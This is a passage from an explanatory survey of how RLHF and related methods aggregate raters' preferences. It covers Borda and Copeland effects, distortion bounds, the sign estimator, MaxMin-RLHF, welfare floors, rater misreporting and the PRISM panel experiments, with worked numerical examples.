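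Votes carry more information if raters sometimes vote against their favourite. Suppose each rater votes at random according to the Bradley–Terry model, using their own utilities. Someone with 1 unit at stake then votes for their favourite 73 per cent of the time, and someone with 4 units at stake does so 98 per cent of the time. B now wins with 59 per cent of the votes, because A's supporters often vote for B. The table shows how large A's group would have to be for A to win.

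| Method of choosing | B's supporters gain 4 | B's supporters gain 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled votes, everyone votes for their favourite | over 50% | over 50% |
| Pooled votes, random according to Bradley–Terry | over 68% | over 68% |
| Total utility | over 80% | over 98% |

Raters' hesitation moves the result towards total utility, but only up to a point. A person who always votes the same way cannot show that they care ten times as much. Aouad and colleagues describe a case where 70 per cent of users gain 1 unit from an option and the rest lose M units. The pooled scores favour the option however large M is, so the harm to the population has no limit.

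Hesitation is also an unreliable sign of how much people care. A careless or tired rater votes inconsistently even on things they care about a lot, and can't be told apart in the fit from someone who is nearly indifferent. This is a version of the problem Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey described, that an analyst can't infer the unit of utility from people's choices.

### Choices in the pipeline that change the rule

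Many companies take several votes on each pair of answers and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the scores. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many of the others they beat in a majority vote. In the example with three answers, A beats B and C, and B beats C, so A ranks first instead of B. The majority vote here changes which answer the chatbot learns to give, though an engineer may regard it as a way to clean up noisy labels.

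Borda scores also depend on the pool of candidate answers, as the next table shows for the same raters with different pools. The paraphrases of A are so close to A that raters split evenly between A and its paraphrases.

| Pool | A | B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.40 | A |
| A, B and C | 0.60 | 0.70 | B |
| A, three paraphrases of A, B and C | 0.54 | 0.52 | A |

No rater's opinion of A or B changes from row to row. Including C helps B because every rater prefers B to C, while adding paraphrases of A hurts B by giving it more opponents that usually beat it. Language models readily produce many versions of the same answer, so the number in the pool depends partly on how the engineer sampled them.

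Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. The trainer is again choosing a unit, and can give equal weight to each string of text or roughly equal weight to each distinct idea. For the remedy to work, someone must also choose how to measure the similarity between two answers.

InstructGPT's designers also had to choose a unit. Their contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. If every pair had equal weight, a prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four. The designers instead averaged the loss over the pairs within each prompt, so that every prompt counted equally. They changed the unit for a technical reason, as Gboard's engineers did when they switched to counting devices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the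 method, explains that pairs from the same prompt are highly correlated, and that scattering them through the training data made the reward model overfit, or learn peculiarities of those examples instead of general patterns.

Ouyang and colleagues also kept at most 200 prompts from any one customer account, which limits the heaviest customers' influence much as the privacy cap limited that of heavy typists. Neither measure gives raters equal influence, and a contractor who ranks answers to more prompts has more influence on the scores.

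Real reward models can't give each answer whatever score fits best, because they calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a proof by Ge and colleagues that, when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the fit can rank one answer below another even though every rater prefers the first. That violates the Pareto principle, which all the welfare rules in this comparison respect at least in a weak form. The proof shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

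### Answering like a randomly drawn rater

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares pooled training to a lottery. For each query, the lottery selects one rater at random, each with a probability equal to their share of the votes on that query, and gives the answer that rater picks. Under certain assumptions, a model trained on pooled votes gives every person the same expected utility as this lottery.

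The assumptions are:

- Each person's utility from an answer is a weighted sum of a fixed list of features, with weights that differ between people.
- The mix of queries is the same in training and in use.
- The model chooses between two answers at random, with the probabilities that its scores predict, instead of always giving the one with the higher score.

The proof uses the same condition as the Borda result, that no small change in the model lowers the loss. When scores are weighted sums of features, this condition implies that the answers the model picks have the same average features as the answers the raters picked. Each person's utility depends only on those averages, so the model and the lottery are equally good for everyone. The two may still differ on a particular query, because the averages are taken over all queries.

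In the case where 55 raters slightly prefer A and 45 strongly prefer B, the lottery gives A 55 per cent of the time. The table compares three policies against a coin toss between the two answers by summing the utilities of the 100 raters.

| Policy | A's supporters (55) | B's supporters (45) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | +27.5 | −90 | −62.5 |
| Random rater | +2.75 | −9 | −6.25 |
| Always B | −27.5 | +90 | **+62.5** |

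The lottery does slightly worse than the coin toss, but much better than giving A every time. Whether a real chatbot behaves more like the lottery or more like always giving A depends on how hard the engineers push towards high scores in the third step of RLHF. A's score is only 0.2 higher, so if the untuned model gives both answers equally often and the tuned one follows the scores exactly as Bradley–Terry predicts, A appears 55 per cent of the time. If the engineers multiply the scores by ten, A appears 88 per cent of the time, and with larger multipliers it appears almost always. The lottery describes the mildest of these settings, and the Borda result shows which answer wins in the most extreme one.

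Whether raters can gain by voting tactically also depends on the assumptions. In the lottery, if everyone votes for their favourite in each pair, no rater can gain by lying. For example, if the 60 per cent pretended to prefer C to B, they would get C more often when the model had to choose between those two. If votes are instead random according to Bradley–Terry, a rater gains by exaggerating, which means voting more consistently than their real preferences would lead them to.

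The lottery can lose almost all of the utility that the best policy would achieve. The worst cases resemble the example above, in which a small group cares intensely and a large one leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot answers. They did not find it in such an extreme form, and a lottery that gave all raters equal chances lost only a limited share of the best total. However, both pooled training and the policy that maximised total utility left some of the 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers worse off than a coin toss would have. Designers can prevent this by setting a minimum for each person's welfare, though doing so reduces total utility.

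These results depend on how well the features describe what people want. For the chatbot answers, Wojtowicz and colleagues used 15 features, and they don't claim that 15 are enough. If the list leaves out something that matters to a minority, the calculated welfare leaves it out too.

### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far any method that relies only on votes can fall short of the utilitarian optimum. They measure this by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 2 means the method always delivers at least half of the best achievable average.

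They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assume that a rater chooses y over z with probability σ(β × (utility of y − utility of z)). The higher β is, the more closely raters' choices follow their utilities. At β = 4.6, a rater picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1 per cent of the time.

Even unlimited votes don't bring the distortion down to 1. Suppose that at this β about 19 per cent of raters get a utility of 1 from answer a and nothing from any other. The remaining 81 per cent get 0.1 from every answer except a, which gives them nothing. Almost every vote from the first group favours a, while the second group, with little at stake, picks a 39 per cent of the time. Raters as a whole therefore split evenly over every pair of answers. Answer a has an average utility of 0.19 and the others have 0.08, but the pooled votes make them all look the same.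 With many answers to choose from, any method that uses one vote per person will almost certainly fail to pick a.

Gölz and colleagues prove that in the worst case every such method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

One existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves this figure exactly. It trains a model to win at least half the votes against every other model the engineers allow, without scoring individual answers. If one answer beats all others by majority vote, and nothing limits how far the model may change, the model learns to give that answer. Sometimes no such answer exists. If three equal groups rank the answers A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B, each answer loses to another by two to one, and the model learns to give each a third of the time.

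For RLHF without a penalty for changing the model, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper limit equal to the square of the same expression.

| Chance of picking the worst answer over the best | β | Nash learning | RLHF, upper limit without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 1.37 | 1.89 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.46 | 11.97 |

The guarantees get weaker as raters become more consistent, because consistent votes carry less information about how much people care. RLHF's true worst case may be lower than this limit, but for large β it is at least about β, twice the figure for Nash learning.

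When training penalizes moving away from the original model, Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. This growth comes from a mismatch between the answers raters compare and the answers the model can give. Here is a small version of Gölz and colleagues' example, again with β at 4.6.

| Raters | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|
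| 4% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 96% | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b wins 4.9 per cent of its votes against c and a wins only 4.6 per cent, because b has a few enthusiasts who almost never vote against it. If 99 per cent of the answers in the comparison pool are c, these votes dominate the fit, and b gets a higher score than a, although a wins 70 per cent of the votes against b. This does no harm if the chatbot can give answer c. But if the original model hardly ever writes c, and the penalty stops it from learning to, training favours b, which has less than a fifth of a's average utility. If the engineer draws the two answers in a pair together instead of independently, the loss can be arbitrarily large at any β.

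The example needs a very lopsided pool, and common practice is probably less extreme. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were between answers from models that had been through only the first step of training, and such a model is also the usual reference point for the penalty. Gölz and colleagues do not give an upper limit for RLHF when the pool matches the original model exactly, so it's unclear how much protection such a match gives.

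They point out that public leaderboards have the same weakness. Chatbot Arena asks visitors to choose between answers from two anonymous chatbots and fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, so its ranking also depends on which chatbots it pairs most often. It deliberately shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often.

Nash learning has the better worst-case guarantee, but RLHF can do better on average utility. When 60 per cent of raters rank A over B over C and 40 per cent rank B over C over A, Nash learning chooses A. RLHF chooses B, which has the higher average utility if every step in every rater's ranking is the same difference in utility. The worst-case guarantee is most useful to a trainer who has no idea how strongly people feel.

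### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues accept that no method can find the average utility from pooled votes in every case, and look for an assumption that makes it possible. They first show that when scores are weighted sums of features and the differences between answers follow a bell curve, ordinary pooling produces weights proportional to an average of the raters' own weights, in which raters count for more when their votes are less predictable. This unpredictability, measured as variance, is 0.25 on a pair where a rater would choose either answer half the time, and 0.0099 where a rater would vote the same way 99 per cent of the time.

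A rater's influence is their share in the average multiplied by the strength of their preferences. Under the bell-curve assumption, the share falls about as fast as the strength rises, so influence levels off. If one rater's utilities typically differ by about 1 between answers and another's by about 4, the second rater has less than twice the first's influence, while a utilitarian average would give them four times as much. Aouad and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the method ends up ignoring the people who care most.

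The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes only the loss. The usual loss penalises a wrong prediction more when the scores are further apart. The sign estimator counts all wrong predictions equally, so its scores agree with as many votes as possible. These scores give the utilitarian ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so that for every person who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less by the same amount. Most votes then go to the answer with the higher average utility, and raters split evenly if the averages are equal.

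The assumption fails for the 55 people who gain 1 unit from A and the 45 who gain 4 from B. B leads by an average of 1.25 units, and nobody is equally far on the other side of that average to balance A's supporters. If everyone votes for their favourite, the sign estimator chooses A, as ordinary pooling does.

| Method | Three answers (60% and 40%) | Two answers (gains of 1 and 4) |
|---|---|---|
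| Ordinary pooling | B | A |
| Majority vote first | A | A |
| Nash learning | A | A |
| Sign estimator | A | A |
| Total utility | depends on strength of preference | B |

The alternatives to ordinary pooling all rank each pair as the majority does where possible, and a lopsided dispute distorts their results in the same way.

Aouad and colleagues tested the estimator on 200 simulated people. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a language model, summaries of real people's answers to a survey of about 500 questions. They asked it how likely each person was to prefer one chatbot answer to the other in 43,834 pairs. They then fitted a utility function to each simulated person and treated the average of these functions as the truth.

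| Measure of error | Ordinary pooling | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Angle between the estimated and true average weights | 63° | 41° |
| Pairs ranked differently from the true average | about 12% | 8% |

The simulated people's utilities weren't symmetric, so the method can help even when its assumption doesn't hold exactly. It also beat a more complicated method that tracked who cast each vote and sorted people into two, three or five groups with similar tastes. The method's advantage over ordinary pooling grew when the simulated people disagreed more.

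This evidence is encouraging but indirect. A language model's guesses about 200 people may be more alike than the people are, and on a typical pair of answers, two simulated people's chances of preferring a given answer differed by only about 10 percentage points. The estimator also needs more data to become precise. Its guaranteed error shrinks with the cube root of the number of votes, so halving the error takes about eight times as many votes. Minimizing the number of wrong predictions by gradient descent is also hard, because a small change in the scores usually leaves that number unchanged, so the researchers used a smooth approximation.

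### Collecting more than one vote

A trainer can also ask raters for better information, such as a numerical score for each answer instead of a choice between two. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting these scores by squared error would recover the average utility, provided the scores measure utility on a scale that means the same for everyone. That condition brings back the problem of comparing one person's utility with another's. Halpern and colleagues mention response times as another clue, since people may decide faster when they care more.

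Even two votes from each person can help distinguish indifference from strong opposing tastes. In the example where 19 per cent of raters love answer a and pooled votes split evenly over every pair, suppose each rater compares a with two different answers and makes errors independently. If everyone were indifferent, 25 per cent would choose a both times. In the example, about 31 per cent do, because the enthusiasts choose it nearly every time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two votes per person are enough to identify the mix of tastes in the population, and a trainer could then maximise any welfare function, including Nash welfare. One vote per person isn't enough, because a population indifferent between two answers produces the same totals as one split evenly between strong opposing views.

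The trainer has to record which votes came from the same person, and the standard loss doesn't use that record. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a trainer who has this record and knows each rater's preferences could reweight the votes on each query so that ordinary training recovers the raters' average preferences, or any weighted average of them. If every rater has the same weight on every query, the votes determine at most one model, whatever mix of queries the trainer chooses.

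## Protecting minorities when a language model is tuned

A trainer who records which votes came from the same person can see whose preferences an average overrides, and can choose a rule that protects those people. In 2024 several research teams proposed doing this by applying maximin to groups of raters. Newer proposals set a minimum for each person or let the model give different people different answers.

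### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that a single reward model cannot serve a population with diverse tastes. With enough votes, pooled training learns a mixture of the groups' choices in which each group counts by its share of the votes. If a group with 80 per cent of the votes picks an answer 90 per cent of the time, and everyone else picks it 10 per cent of the time, the pooled figure is 74 per cent. They prove that the distance between the pooled reward model and a group's own is at least a constant times

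ε × (1 − η)

where η is the group's share of the votes and ε measures how much its choices stand out from other groups'. A language model tuned on the pooled scores then falls short of one tuned for that group alone, and the guaranteed shortfall is largest for small groups with unusual tastes.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but a similar gap affects their own method. If two groups want different answers, no shared model can give both of them what they would get from a model of their own. The result explains who loses most under pooling, but not which compromise is right. Their choice is maximin:

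1. Start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's votes.
2. Refit each reward model on the raters assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the assignments settle.
3. Find the cluster of raters with the lowest expected reward under the current language model.
4. Adjust the language model to raise that cluster's reward, with the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, and return to step 3.

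The first test used GPT-2, a small language model, and film reviews. In the simulated votes, 80 per cent of raters preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Pooled training produced positive but wordy text, while maximin training produced text that was both positive and short. This was an easy case because the majority didn't care about length and the minority didn't care about sentiment, so a short, positive review satisfied both groups.

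In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated 30 raters in each of two groups, and the clustering sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. The researchers also trained pooled reward models on both groups, and accuracy on the smaller group's votes fell from 70 to 42 per cent, which is worse than guessing, as the ratio went from 1:1 to 10:1. The next table shows how often GPT-4, judging by each group's tastes, preferred the tuned model's answers to the untuned model's, averaged over three pairs of groups.

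| Training | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.0% | 45.4% |

For the smaller group, maximin scores 12 points higher than 10:1 pooling, and the larger group does no worse. But the clusters came from an evenly split set of raters, so 1:1 pooling is the fairer comparison, and maximin gains only about 4 points over it. Each group's result comes from 50 test prompts, so a difference of that size could be due to chance. Most of the improvement comes from giving the groups equal shares, as in the worst-group tests on photographs. *MPO* (2025) lists MaxMin-RLHF among methods with practical limitations and proposes mixing models already trained for different preferences instead.

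### Labelled groups instead of clusters

Clustering is unnecessary if the trainer already knows each rater's group. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also does without a separate reward model. It starts from direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model itself to make preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. It then applies group DRO to that method's loss, so that the group with the highest loss gains weight. The prompt includes the group's label, so the model can answer groups differently.

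Ramesh and colleagues tested a variant of this method on Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, with survey questions from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most popular answer as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the highest loss of any country and raised the lowest accuracy. The protection applies only to countries, since Nigerians who disagree with the most popular Nigerian answer have no weight. They add that the method offers no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are equally hard to learn.

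As with reward models, a high loss here means that a group's votes are badly predicted, not that the group is badly served. Some groups' votes are also harder to predict than others', the problem that led Erraji and colleagues to compare each client's loss with the lowest loss that client could reach. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) similarly criticize the worst-group rule because a group below the maximum can still be far from its own best result.

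Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, separate learning what each group wants from choosing a compromise. They estimate a reward function for each group and assume that all the functions draw on a small set of shared features, so data from one group help to estimate another's. They then choose the model with the highest welfare under the least favourable rewards that fit the data. They measure welfare by the utilitarian sum, the Nash product or the minimum, which they call egalitarian. They credit Bakker and colleagues (2022) with using the alpha family to tune models towards consensus.

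Their main example has two equally large groups.

| Answer | Reward, group 1 | Reward, group 2 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | **0.25** | **0.5** |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Raters as a whole split evenly on every pair, so pooled training can't identify B as the compromise. Zhong and colleagues present this as a failure of pooling, but a utilitarian would not, because all three answers give the same total reward. Under the other two rules, B is the sole solution only if the model must always give the same answer, because an even chance of A or C gives both groups the same expected reward as B.

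### Welfare floors

A designer who cares about more than the worst-off can maximise average welfare while requiring that nobody fall below a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues develop this approach for models that choose between two answers, measuring each person's welfare relative to a coin toss. With a floor of zero, nobody does worse than if the model had chosen at random.

Suppose two questions each have two possible answers, A and B. On both questions, 80 per cent of raters would gain 2 units from getting A instead of B. The other 20 per cent would lose 3 units on question 1 and 6 on question 2. For each question, a person's welfare is their gain from A multiplied by the chance of A minus one half, counting losses as negative gains. Their total welfare is the sum over both questions.

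| Rule | Chance of A, question 1 | Chance of A, question 2 | Welfare of each of the 80% | Welfare of each of the 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 100% | 2 | −4.5 | **0.7** |
| Floor of −1 | 100% | 42% | 0.83 | −1 | 0.47 |
| Floor of 0 | 100% | 25% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Maximin | 100% | 19% | 0.375 | **0.375** | 0.375 |

The floor changes the answers to question 2, where the minority has the most at stake, while the majority still decides the answer to question 1. Maximin is the special case in which the designer sets the floor at the highest level that everyone can reach at once.

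Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a model with floors also maximises an ordinary weighted sum,

(w₁ + η₁)U₁ + … + (wₙ + ηₙ)Uₙ

where U is a person's welfare, w is their original weight, and η is an extra weight that is zero for anyone above the floor. In the example, the original weights make A on question 2 worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4, so the planner always chooses it. Raising the minority's combined weight from 0.2 to 0.267 brings this value down to zero. The planner is then indifferent on question 2, and the floor determines how often A appears.

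The extra weight is also the amount by which the average falls for each unit the floor rises. Here it is 0.067, so raising the floor from −1 to 0 lowers the average from 0.467 to 0.4. As the floor rises, this rate stays the same or increases. If only the minority had a floor, raising it above 1.5 would mean changing the answers to question 1 as well, and the average would then fall five times as much per unit.

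The largest test used the 2,387 raters of chatbot answers, who came from five countries. Without a floor, pooled training, the highest-average rule and the random-rater lottery all left some raters worse off than a coin toss would have. The model's choices went against these raters' preferences more than with them, when each preference was weighted by how strongly the rater felt about the question. The floors removed all harm beyond the chosen limit but lowered average welfare, and floors closer to zero lowered it more. Wojtowicz and colleagues chart the results but do not state how many raters were harmed or by what percentage each floor lowered average welfare.

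The researchers traced the other raters' losses to a small number of raters at the floor. Removing one of these people from the data would benefit almost everyone else, because the model could move back towards the highest average. The same was true when the researchers let each person lose at most 5 per cent of their best possible welfare. However, the estimates of who makes whom worse off are rough. The researchers had about 57 votes per rater, and when they made separate estimates from each half of every rater's votes, the two sets had a correlation of only 0.39. Some raters may therefore be at the floor because of a poor estimate of what they want, and the method would still give them extra weight.

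### Giving different people different answers

Gölz and colleagues showed that Nash learning limits how much average utility a population can lose. Brodkey and colleagues report a related 2026 result by Oko and colleagues for RLHF that truncates its scores. If raters compare answers drawn independently from the original model, the distortion of this kind of RLHF grows only in proportion to β, so drawing the answers this way gives some protection. Both results concern the average over everyone, so a small group can still do badly.

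Brodkey and colleagues extend the guarantee to every group on a list at once, for systems that know which groups a user belongs to. They compare each group's average utility with the average that the best fixed mix of answers for that group would give. If the groups don't overlap, an engineer can train on each one separately. But one user may be a woman, a nurse and over sixty, and the best answers for those groups may differ. Training separately for every combination of 20 groups could create over a million training problems, most with hardly any data.

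Their method avoids this by keeping one mix of answers and one weight for each group:

1. When a user arrives, blend the mixes of all the groups the user belongs to, giving more influence to groups with higher weights.
2. Show the user two answers and record which one they prefer.
3. In each of the user's groups, shift the mix towards the preferred answer, and raise the group's weight if its mix did better in this comparison than the blend.
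4. After the last vote, average the blends from all rounds to get the final policy.

With enough votes, every group's distortion is at most the limit that Nash learning guarantees for the whole population. The number of votes required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups but is inversely proportional to a group's size, so protecting a group with 1 per cent of users takes about ten times as many votes as protecting one with 10 per cent. If a group's members share a favourite answer and the model is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. No method can improve on the general limit when membership is unrelated to what people want.

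Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, sorting the people into overlapping groups by age, gender, expertise, having children and working from home. They also had a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" as sixteen different characters. They turned some of the ratings into votes for training and used other people's ratings to measure welfare. The figures are the average distortion for the worst-served group.

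| Method | Coffees | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | **1.08** | **1.07** |
| Same method without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee study, both methods that ignored groups raised average welfare but left several groups worse off than serving the coffees at random. Groupwise learning did better for every group tested. The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a tenth of the data, and neither study asked people to rate a chatbot's answers, so the gains for real users could be smaller.

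A trainer without raters' names or group labels can still avoid using a single score. In 2025 Halpern, Micha, Procaccia and Shapira proposed learning a set of reward models that is pairwise calibrated. As Brodkey and colleagues summarise it, this means that the share of models that prefer one answer to another must match the share of raters who do. If 60 per cent of raters rank A over B over C and 40 per cent rank B over C over A, three models with the majority's ranking and two with the minority's reproduce all the win rates, which no single score could do.

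Such a set records disagreement but not necessarily who disagrees. In the example from Zhong and colleagues, raters split evenly on every pair because half rank A over B over C and half rank them in reverse. The votes would look the same if half ranked B over A over C and half ranked C over A over B. The natural compromise is B for the actual raters but would be A for the hypothetical ones. A maximin rule applied to a calibrated set could therefore protect groups that don't exist.

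### Scores without a common zero

Maximin depends on which group is worst off, and votes can't show this. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score in one cluster changes none of its predicted votes. But under MaxMin-RLHF, that cluster might no longer count as the worst off, and training would then try to raise a different cluster's scores.

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximise the reward of a general population while keeping a protected group's reward above a minimum. They point out that an absolute minimum requires someone to fix the zero of the reward scale. Requiring a minimum improvement over the original model avoids this problem, because any constant added to the group's scores cancels out.

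A shared baseline fixes the zero of people's scores but not the unit. A group that votes carelessly ends up with scores close together, so its gains and losses both look small. If the minority's scores in the two-question example were half as large, maximin would give A 15 per cent of the time on question 2 instead of 19. A floor of zero would still give A 25 per cent of the time, since halving someone's scores can't turn a loss into a gain. Requiring that nobody do worse than the baseline therefore needs no comparison between people, which is a strong reason to prefer it to maximin. The designer still has to compare people's units when maximising the average above the floor.

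### Small groups and insincere ones

Maximin ignores how many people are in the worst-off group. If the dissenters in the two-question example were 1 per cent of raters instead of 20, maximin would choose the same answers. The average would be 0.375, when it could be 1.94. A floor of zero would raise the average only to 0.5.

Clustering limits this partly by accident, because when a trainer looks for two clusters, a single eccentric rater usually ends up in one of them with other raters. But the number of clusters determines which minorities get any protection, much as the list of groups does in group DRO.

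Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a constraint they call public spirit, which lets the model make a person worse off only if average welfare rises enough. At its middle setting, nobody's loss may exceed the average gain. The permitted loss therefore depends on how many people dissent. In the example, each dissenter would lose 0.43 if dissenters were 20 per cent of raters and 0.73 if they were 1 per cent, matching the average gain in each case. The designer has to choose how much sacrifice to ask for, but one person can no longer keep everyone else's gains close to zero.

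Raters can also exploit these rules by misreporting their preferences. Suppose the 20 per cent vote as if A cost them 5 units on question 1 instead of 3. With a floor of zero, the model still gives A on that question, but it compensates them by giving A on question 2 only 8 per cent of the time. Their true welfare rises from 0 to 1, while the majority's falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Under maximin, the same lie raises their true welfare from 0.375 to 1.125.

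Under pooled training, too, a group can gain by exaggerating, but its share of the votes limits its influence. Under maximin, even a tiny group can keep gaining until someone else appears worst-off. Zhong and colleagues assume raters are honest, and cite a proof by Kleine Buening and colleagues that procedures like theirs can reward dishonesty.

The random-rater lottery can remove the incentive to lie, but for the 2,387 raters it produced 26 per cent less total welfare than the best achievable. Brodkey and colleagues mention a method by Kim and colleagues (2026) that represents groups in proportion to their size and limits the gain from misreporting, without requiring complete honesty. How much protection against lying a designer needs depends on who votes. Paid contractors have little reason to lie about their tastes, while an organised group of users has more, especially if it knows that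 the system gives priority to whoever seems worst off.

### Conflicts that personal models leave

Many of these conflicts disappear if different people can get different answers. Brodkey and colleagues give the case of two equally common types of user who prefer different answers, each getting a utility of 1 from the preferred answer and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats everyone alike yields an average of 0.5, while one that gives each type its preferred answer yields 1 for everyone. In the example about college applications, a chatbot could tell poorer students about Pell Grants without changing anyone else's answers. But this would require identifying those students, and some might prefer not to disclose their finances.

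The groupwise guarantees also cover only what people gain from the answers they receive themselves. A person who wants a chatbot to refuse to write insults about their religion gains little from a personal version that refuses only them. Some outcomes can't be personalized. Two of the datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues used concern who should receive a donated kidney and where a charity should send surplus food. Each kidney goes to one patient, whatever the respondents prefer.

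In those two datasets, people mostly agreed about which features should count in a recipient's favour but differed over how much. People disagreed more sharply about chatbot answers and about whom a self-driving car should spare. A company can give each user a different chatbot, but a car has to make one decision for both its passengers and the pedestrians in front of it.

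## Choosing raters and spending the labelling budget

Maximin and welfare floors can protect only people whose preferences the trainer has collected. Someone outside the rater pool has a weight of zero under every rule, and the model serves them well only if some raters want similar things.

In the earlier case, 55 people would each gain 1 unit from answer A and 45 would each gain 4 from answer B. A trainer who can measure those gains could pick the answer with the higher total among raters. If 31 of B's supporters are missing from the pool, the other 14 still give B a total of 56 units against A's 55, so the missing people get the answer they wanted. If 32 are missing, A wins, and the whole population is 125 units worse off than with B.

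A trainer who knows who will use the model can reweight votes to correct for a group that is underrepresented among the raters, but not for a group with no raters. If the group makes up a share p of the people affected and a share s of the raters, multiplying its members' votes by p/s restores its influence. A group with 20 per cent of the users and 2 of 100 raters needs a factor of ten, so two people's quirks count as the views of a fifth of the users.

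### Panels that choose a model for others

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when some people choose a language model for others. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, most of whom talked with language models on topics of their choice, including controversial ones. Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

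The researchers used these ratings to simulate a choice of model for the United States:

1. Draw a panel at random under one of seven schemes. Four schemes draw 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. The others draw 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 or over.
2. Average each panel member's ratings of each model, then average across members, and pick the model with the highest result.
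3. Impose that model on one of four populations (the whole sample, people who are not men, non-white people or people under 45) and calculate its average welfare.
4. Repeat with new panels to see how much welfare varies.

The second step is to average per user, so panel members who talk more have no extra influence. Welfare was either a population's mean rating of the model or the chance that a person rated the model highest in an opening turn that included it.

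Smaller representative panels were more likely to pick a worse model. Panels of 100 men also did worse for the US population than representative panels of 100, which were at least as likely to reach any given level of welfare. Panels of 100 white people appeared to do better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but they left non-white people worse off.

A panel can serve a population better by leaving part of it out, possibly for statistical reasons. In this invented case, 70 per cent of the population is white, and the difference between one person's ratings of the two models has a standard deviation of 20 points.

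| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating, white people | 70 | 68 |
| Mean rating, non-white people | 60 | 64 |
| Mean rating, everyone | **67.0** | 66.8 |
| Chance that a representative panel of 100 picks it | 54% | 46% |
| Chance that an all-white panel of 100 picks it | 84% | 16% |

Model X is slightly better on average, but a representative panel can hardly detect a gap of 0.2 points and chooses almost at random. An all-white panel sees a 2-point gap, so it picks X more reliably. This raises the population's average very slightly but lowers non-white people's average by more than a point. A utilitarian would have to prefer the all-white panel here, and a prioritarian probably would not. But if non-white people rated X just one point lower, at 59 instead of 60, Y would be better on average, and the all-white panel would usually pick the wrong model.

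No panel could have pleased most people, because even the model with the best record was the favourite in only 45 per cent of the opening turns in which it appeared, usually against three others. That share could only be lower if the model faced all 20 rivals at once.

The UK results were similar, but the evidence has limits. The rebalanced US sample has only 230 people, so it may not be representative in ways the researchers did not measure. The panels chose among finished models, whereas raters normally influence how a company trains one. Kirk and colleagues also can't tell whether groups chose differently because they wanted different answers or because they asked about different things. Topics clearly mattered, since one small open model, zephyr-7b, ranked high in conversations about controversies and much lower when people could talk about anything. The models are now long out of date,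 but that doesn't affect the reasoning about panels.

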